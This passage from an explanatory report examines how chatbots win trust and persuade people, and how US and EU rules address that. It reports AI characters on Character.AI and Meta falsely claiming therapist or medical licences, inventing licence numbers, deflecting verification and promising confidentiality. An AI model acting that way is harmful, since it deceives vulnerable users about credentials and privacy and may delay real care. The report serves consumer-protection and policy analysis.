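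*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result among 554 people who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI, but by 13 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The same model wrote the replies in both cases, with the same instructions. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be warier of AI on matters of health, or may have become warier of it in general.

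Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, but had no reason to exclude similarly suspicious people from the AI group. If those 87 changed their minds as much as the AI group did, including them would narrow the gap from about 6 points to 4. If those 87 didn't change their minds at all, the gap would be less than 2 points. The researchers found no difference between the excluded and remaining participants in age, education or initial belief, but suspicious people may still be harder to persuade.

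Labels saying who produced a written message seem to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point decrease to a 2.0-point increase.

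This is good evidence that labels don't have a large effect, at least on issues that few people have firm views on. However, the label described the AI as an expert, and a plainer label such as "AI-generated" might have a different effect. Older people may also react more to labels, since older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in some earlier studies judged arguments less persuasive when an AI was named as the author. But people may rate an argument poorly and still be influenced by it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, calling the adviser human raised trust but did not make its replies more influential.

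The clearest evidence that a chatbot's credibility affects how well it persuades comes from an experiment that tried to reduce it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's head with one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, but by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw this one, who also argued back more.

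A chatbot's reputation can affect how persuasive it is even when its arguments stay much the same, but most of the persuasive effect remained after a fairly aggressive warning. However, the warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment can't show how persuasive a chatbot would be if its users thoroughly distrusted it.

### When confidence changes but decisions don't

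In *Personalized to Persuade*, the experiment on flood defences, participants decided whether to approve the risk budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after the assistant disputed the experts' advice. Yazan and colleagues varied the assistant's tone and whether it tied its explanations to the participant's background.

The table shows how much less each version reduced confidence in the experts than the plainest one did.

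| | Neutral tone | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Most persuasive | 7.2 points less |
| Personal explanation | 7.1 points less | 3.6 points less (not significant) |

Personal explanations made the neutral assistant less persuasive. They added about 21 words to each answer without saying anything new about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the density of claims. But dilution doesn't explain why personal explanations didn't make the friendly assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people expect a friendly assistant to mention their background but find it odd from a neutral one.

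Decisions were similar in all four versions. Among people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. Some may have switched because every answer ended by encouraging them to reconsider the budget. The experiment had no group that decided twice without talking to the assistant, so it can't show exactly how many decisions the assistant changed.

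A change in confidence may not change people's decisions, partly because a decision has a threshold. If people approve the budget whenever their confidence in the experts is at least 50, someone who drops from 90 to 60 still approves it, while someone who drops from 52 to 48 no longer does. If people's confidence were spread evenly over the scale, a 7-point shift would change only about 7% of decisions.

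The experiment detected no change in people's decisions, but it was too small to rule out an effect of tone and personalisation. With about 100 people in each version, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The two questions also measured different things. A participant might respect the experts but prefer to spend the money on other public services, or doubt them but approve the budget to be safe. Trust was also only loosely related to decisions. People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant's competence lower but were more likely to follow its advice.

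The same gap appeared when people who had discussed conspiracy theories wrote mock social media posts. Costello and colleagues found that debunking greatly improved the posts, while promoting a theory had little effect on them. Some people may have found a theory more plausible after the discussion but been unwilling to repeat it in public.

### How to tell evidence from trust-seeking language

Evidence gives a user a reason to believe a claim no matter who presents it, while trust-seeking language such as "you can rely on me" does so only if the speaker is reliable. The difference is less clear with a chatbot, because a statistic that the user can't check is only as reliable as the chatbot that supplied it. An invented statistic can therefore work much like trust-seeking language, making an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be true.

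This also limits what the experiments on labels can show. If people accept unchecked facts as readily from an AI as from a human expert, changing the label will make no difference, even though they are trusting the speaker in both cases. Much of a chatbot's persuasive power may depend on trust, even when trust doesn't explain why one chatbot is more persuasive than another.

A useful measure is how much better a chatbot is at moving people towards the truth than away from it:

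truth advantage = shift towards true conclusions − shift towards false conclusions

If we treat the conspiracy theories as false, GPT-4o's advantage in arguing for the truth was 1 point (12.9 − 11.9) when it could lie and 6.4 points (11.0 − 4.6) when it had to be accurate. Real evidence should increase this advantage, because true conclusions usually have more evidence behind them. A promise of reliability should move people about equally in both directions and leave the advantage unchanged.

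The experiment described earlier, which is still missing from the research, would compare "you can trust me on this" with filler of the same length. Researchers could also compare trust-seeking language directly with evidence by adding two versions, one with real evidence and sources and one with invented evidence. Comparing these two would show how much of the effect comes from evidence and how much from the appearance of evidence.

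The researchers could then tell half the participants that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them regardless of the truth, but not refute anything it said. Beliefs based on trust in the chatbot should weaken, while beliefs based on sources that participants had read themselves should mostly survive. Costello and colleagues did something similar after their experiments, and participants' belief fell below its starting level. But they revealed the deception and corrected the false claims at the same time, so their results can't show whether people changed their minds because they stopped trusting the chatbot or because they saw better evidence.

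## Claimed credentials, advertising and the rules on winning trust

When a therapist says she is licensed, the claim is evidence of her competence because an outside body has checked her training. Chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio have claimed to be licensed therapists without holding any licence. Both services let users create characters, which are chatbots with their own names and personalities.

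### What the characters told people

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate both companies. They sent the same request to state attorneys general and mental health licensing boards. The Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) includes conversations from the groups' own tests.

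Character.AI's most popular therapy character, "Therapist", had logged 46 million interactions. It told testers it had worked in therapy since 1999 and was a Licensed Clinical Professional Counselor. When they asked for its licence number, it said its code of ethics forbade sharing one, which was also false. This may be worse than inventing a number, because it discouraged the one check that would have exposed the claim.

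Meta's "therapyy" character gave more detail, providing licence details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, then for 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" to a page that didn't exist. Another Meta character gave a reporter from the news site 404 Media a licence number and offered to help her verify it, which can reassure people even if they never accept the offer.

In one test, the groups created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and described it as unlicensed. The chatbot still said it held licence number 5255 in North Carolina, but the licensing board's search tool found nobody with that number. The false claim therefore came from the company's model rather than the character's creator. However, the tester had told the chatbot that she "was glad to see you are a licensed therapist", so the model may have been accepting her false premise, as sycophantic models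 often do.

Characters on both services also promised confidentiality, although both companies' privacy policies let them use what people type for purposes such as marketing. "Therapyy" said that the law protected the conversation. Such promises could do harm even if the advice were good, because people may tell a therapist things they would not tell a company.

The companies' best defence is that the characters are fiction. People who chat with a cartoon superhero know his powers aren't real, and the 46 million interactions don't show how many people believed they had found a real therapist. Character.AI also warned that "Therapist" was "not a real person or licensed professional". But the warning was in smaller print than the character's tagline, "I'm a licensed CBT therapist", and it disappeared after the first few messages. Someone who says he is depressed and then asks whether his therapist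 is licensed probably wants a true answer. The companies could have made their models give one, since ChatGPT didn't claim to be licensed when the groups tested it.

### Allegations and findings

The transcripts are good evidence of what the characters wrote, but they don't settle whether the companies broke the law, and no court appears to have ruled on that.

In August 2025, Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools (Texas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI*, 2025). Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state objects to labels such as "psychologists" and "doctors", among many other things.

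Pennsylvania's case is the most directly about credentials. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called "Emilie", which had about 45,500 interactions. He said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

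Pennsylvania's medical board wants the court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. State law doesn't require the board to show that anyone was harmed, which helps its case because the only patient in the complaint is the investigator. The company may point out that a user created the character, Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert. In the North Carolina test, however, the model contradicted what the character's creator had written, which weakens that argument.

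White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that characters on five other services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The reporter sometimes had to write a description to get a doctor character, so the test shows that these services allowed such claims, but it doesn't measure how often users see them.

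Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court what they wanted from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their demands include removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) states as fact that the chatbots posed as licensed professionals. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) refers only to "potential" violations of the law. Both wordings are reasonable, because Minnesota's describes what the chatbots wrote, while Illinois's is about whether it was illegal.

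US courts also haven't settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as free speech. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, the judge in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death wrote in May 2025 only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech. The Consumer Federation's complaint overstates that ruling by citing it as establishing that the Constitution doesn't protect chatbot output. The family settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without resolving the question. Even if a court later treats chatbots' output as speech, American law gives little protection to misleading commercial claims.

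### Why a licence differs from a friendly tone

A licence claim, unlike a cheerful greeting, can be checked against a public register. It also draws on people's trust in the institution that grants the licence. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that the state reserves certain professional titles for people who have met requirements to demonstrate competence. A patient who has never met a doctor can therefore rely on the licensing board's judgement instead of her own.

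A claim to be licensed is good evidence only if unlicensed people rarely make it. Suppose half the people offering therapy on a website hold a licence. All the licensed people say so, but only 5% of the unlicensed people claim a licence, because they could be prosecuted. By Bayes' rule, someone who claims a licence has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or 95%, chance of holding one. If half of the unlicensed people claimed a licence, the chance would fall to 67%. False claims therefore also harm honest therapists by making their real licences less convincing.

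A user who knows she is talking to a chatbot should give its licence claim no weight. But she may not know, or may assume that someone has certified the software. An invented licence number, like an invented citation, looks like evidence to people who don't check it.

How much a false credential influences people is uncertain. In most of the labelling experiments described earlier, calling an adviser a human or an expert didn't make it more persuasive, but those experiments measured changes of opinion. They didn't test whether a claimed licence might lead people to reveal more about themselves or put off seeing a real doctor, which is arguably the greater danger.

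### California's ban on false health credentials

California's governor signed AB 489 in October 2025. Existing law already barred people and corporations from "appropriating a trusted title" but didn't explicitly mention AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) closes the gap in two ways. First, the state's existing bans on words that falsely imply a health-care licence now apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those words. Second, an AI system may not use wording that "indicates or implies" that its advice comes from a licensed human professional. Both provisions cover a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so they apply to what a chatbot writes during a conversation.

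The licensing board for the relevant profession enforces the law and can seek a court order to stop violations. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. If Emilie had claimed a licence in 1% of its 45,500 interactions, and a tenth of those were in California, the company would have committed about 45 violations.

No enforcement case under the law seems to have attracted public attention yet, although boards may have dealt with complaints privately. The Medical Board of California planned to publicise the law in a newsletter and work with another state department on an enforcement code, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

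AB 489 covers only health-care professions, so it doesn't stop chatbots from posing as lawyers or financial advisers. It also lets them seem like therapists in other ways. In August 2026, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* described a character named "Psychologist" that called itself an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". The name could violate the law because it is a protected title in California. The claims about empathy and listening probably don't, though they may win as much of a lonely user's trust as the name does.

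Some states restrict AI therapy itself, not just the claims a chatbot makes. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy in 2026 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). A ban protects people from bad advice that comes without a false credential, but it would also deprive them of a chatbot that helped. AB 489, by contrast, allows a dangerous therapy chatbot as long as it doesn't claim or imply that it is licensed.

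### Manipulation and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act has a much broader rule, banning AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

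A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking insulin by claiming a false medical licence could meet all of these conditions. Most of the designs covered in earlier sections fall between that case and a phrase like "I'm happy to help!", which would almost certainly meet none of them. The rule suits extreme cases better than small effects on millions of people. For example, the chatty manner of Aida, the scripted health assistant, raised trust in false advice, but a regulator would have trouble proving that it changed a particular patient's decision.

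The Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This rule would address characters that claim to be human, but labelling advice as AI doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

In a 2023 blog post for the US FTC, *The Luring Test: AI and the Engineering of Consumer Trust*, Atleson warned companies against using generative AI to manipulate customers. He wrote that people should know whether they are communicating with a machine, and whether an answer is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

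That post isn't a reliable guide to current policy. The FTC describes it as a Business Blog post, and it was never a binding rule. Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites* cites a *Wired* report that the agency removed four years of business guidance posts in March 2025, including material on AI. The report doesn't mention *The Luring Test*, but a post from 2023 would fall within that period. The FTC has since cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which suggests that the agency is less inclined to pursue AI companies. The post was based on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that still applies, so a false credential could still be illegal.

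### Advertising as a conflict of interest

Advertising gives a chatbot company a second customer, whose interests may differ from the user's. A user who asks for a good mattress wants the best one for her money, while the advertiser wants her to buy its own. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots with salespeople, which fits this case well, and recommend that companies clearly disclose their commercial intent and incentives.

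In January 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access*, that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised that the adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label them and keep them separate, and that it would not show users' conversations to advertisers. These are the right promises to make. Adverts create a conflict of interest, but that doesn't prove ChatGPT's answers are biased, just as a newspaper's adverts don't prove its reporting is biased.

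But users can easily check only the labels and the separation. If adverts raised the share of mattress answers that recommend an advertiser's brand from 20% to 23%, no user would notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change with a standard test, researchers would need about 2,900 answers each from accounts with and without adverts. An outside auditor could do this fairly cheaply, and regular published audits would be much better evidence than the promise.

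The separation matters because people are bad at spotting adverts inside an answer. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts woven into its replies. Participants had trouble detecting the adverts and rated replies with unlabelled adverts more highly. Once they learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative and less trustworthy. The experiment tested a design that OpenAI has promised not to use, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT's adverts mislead anyone.

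*Blurred Lines*, an FTC staff study, examined whether people recognise adverts in search results and adverts made to look like ordinary content. A chatbot makes the second kind easier to produce because it can write each user a different recommendation in the same voice as the rest of its answer.

Adverts can also cause a problem without influencing any recommendation, because a company can show more of them when people use its chatbot more. The company therefore gains from whatever brings people back, which may include excessive agreement. Services without adverts can have a similar incentive. After the Consumer Federation's testers stopped using Character.AI, the service emailed them about ten different therapist characters, and the emails were still arriving 18 days later.

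### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is organised around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the earlier advice on style because it thinks more capable models should use judgement when no instruction applies. The document therefore focuses less on particular wording and more on the character that the wording should express.

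In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether that trust is warranted, which is essentially calibrated trust. It compares this to relying on a good encyclopedia, which is sensible even for readers who can't check the entries, as long as they have good reason to think it is accurate. Anthropic also asks Claude to express no more or less confidence than it has and to avoid manipulating people.

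It is also relevant to the therapist characters. A company that builds a product on Claude can give it another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" allows for fiction, since a user who has asked for a play about a doctor doesn't want the doctor to keep breaking character. It is hard to recognise when a user has stopped playing, as the investigator seemed to have done when he described his depression.

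Both documents state aims, and training doesn't always achieve them. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company had to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. How often a model gives in to pressure or sounds sure of a wrong answer is better evidence of its trustworthiness than its developer's stated aims.

### Wording and reliability

Most of these rules govern what a chatbot claims about itself or how it influences people. Few require its answers to be right.

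| Rule or promise | What it governs | Must answers be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | Claims or hints of a health-care licence | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | Harmful techniques that distort decisions | No |
| EU disclosure rule | Whether people know they are talking to a machine | No |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Misleading claims by companies | Only if the company claims they are |
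| State bans on therapy chatbots | Whether a chatbot may offer therapy | No |
| OpenAI's promise on adverts | Whether adverts influence answers | No, but it rules out one source of bias |
| Model Spec and constitution | Honesty, stated confidence and other behaviour | Developers aim for it, but no law enforces these documents |

A chatbot's wording is easier to regulate than its accuracy. An investigator can establish in one conversation that a chatbot has falsely claimed to hold a licence, while measuring its accuracy on medical questions takes hundreds of answers and an expert to mark them. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but general-purpose chatbots usually aren't classed as high-risk. A chatbot that states it is an unlicensed AI could therefore comply with AB 489 and the EU's disclosure rule and still recommend a drug dose five times too high.

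Lawsuits over defective products could give companies a stronger reason to make chatbots reliable. In the May 2025 ruling, the judge allowed claims about defects in the Character.AI app to proceed, but distinguished these from claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. It is unclear whether a wrong dose given by a chatbot would count as a defect or as an idea or expression. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October 2026.
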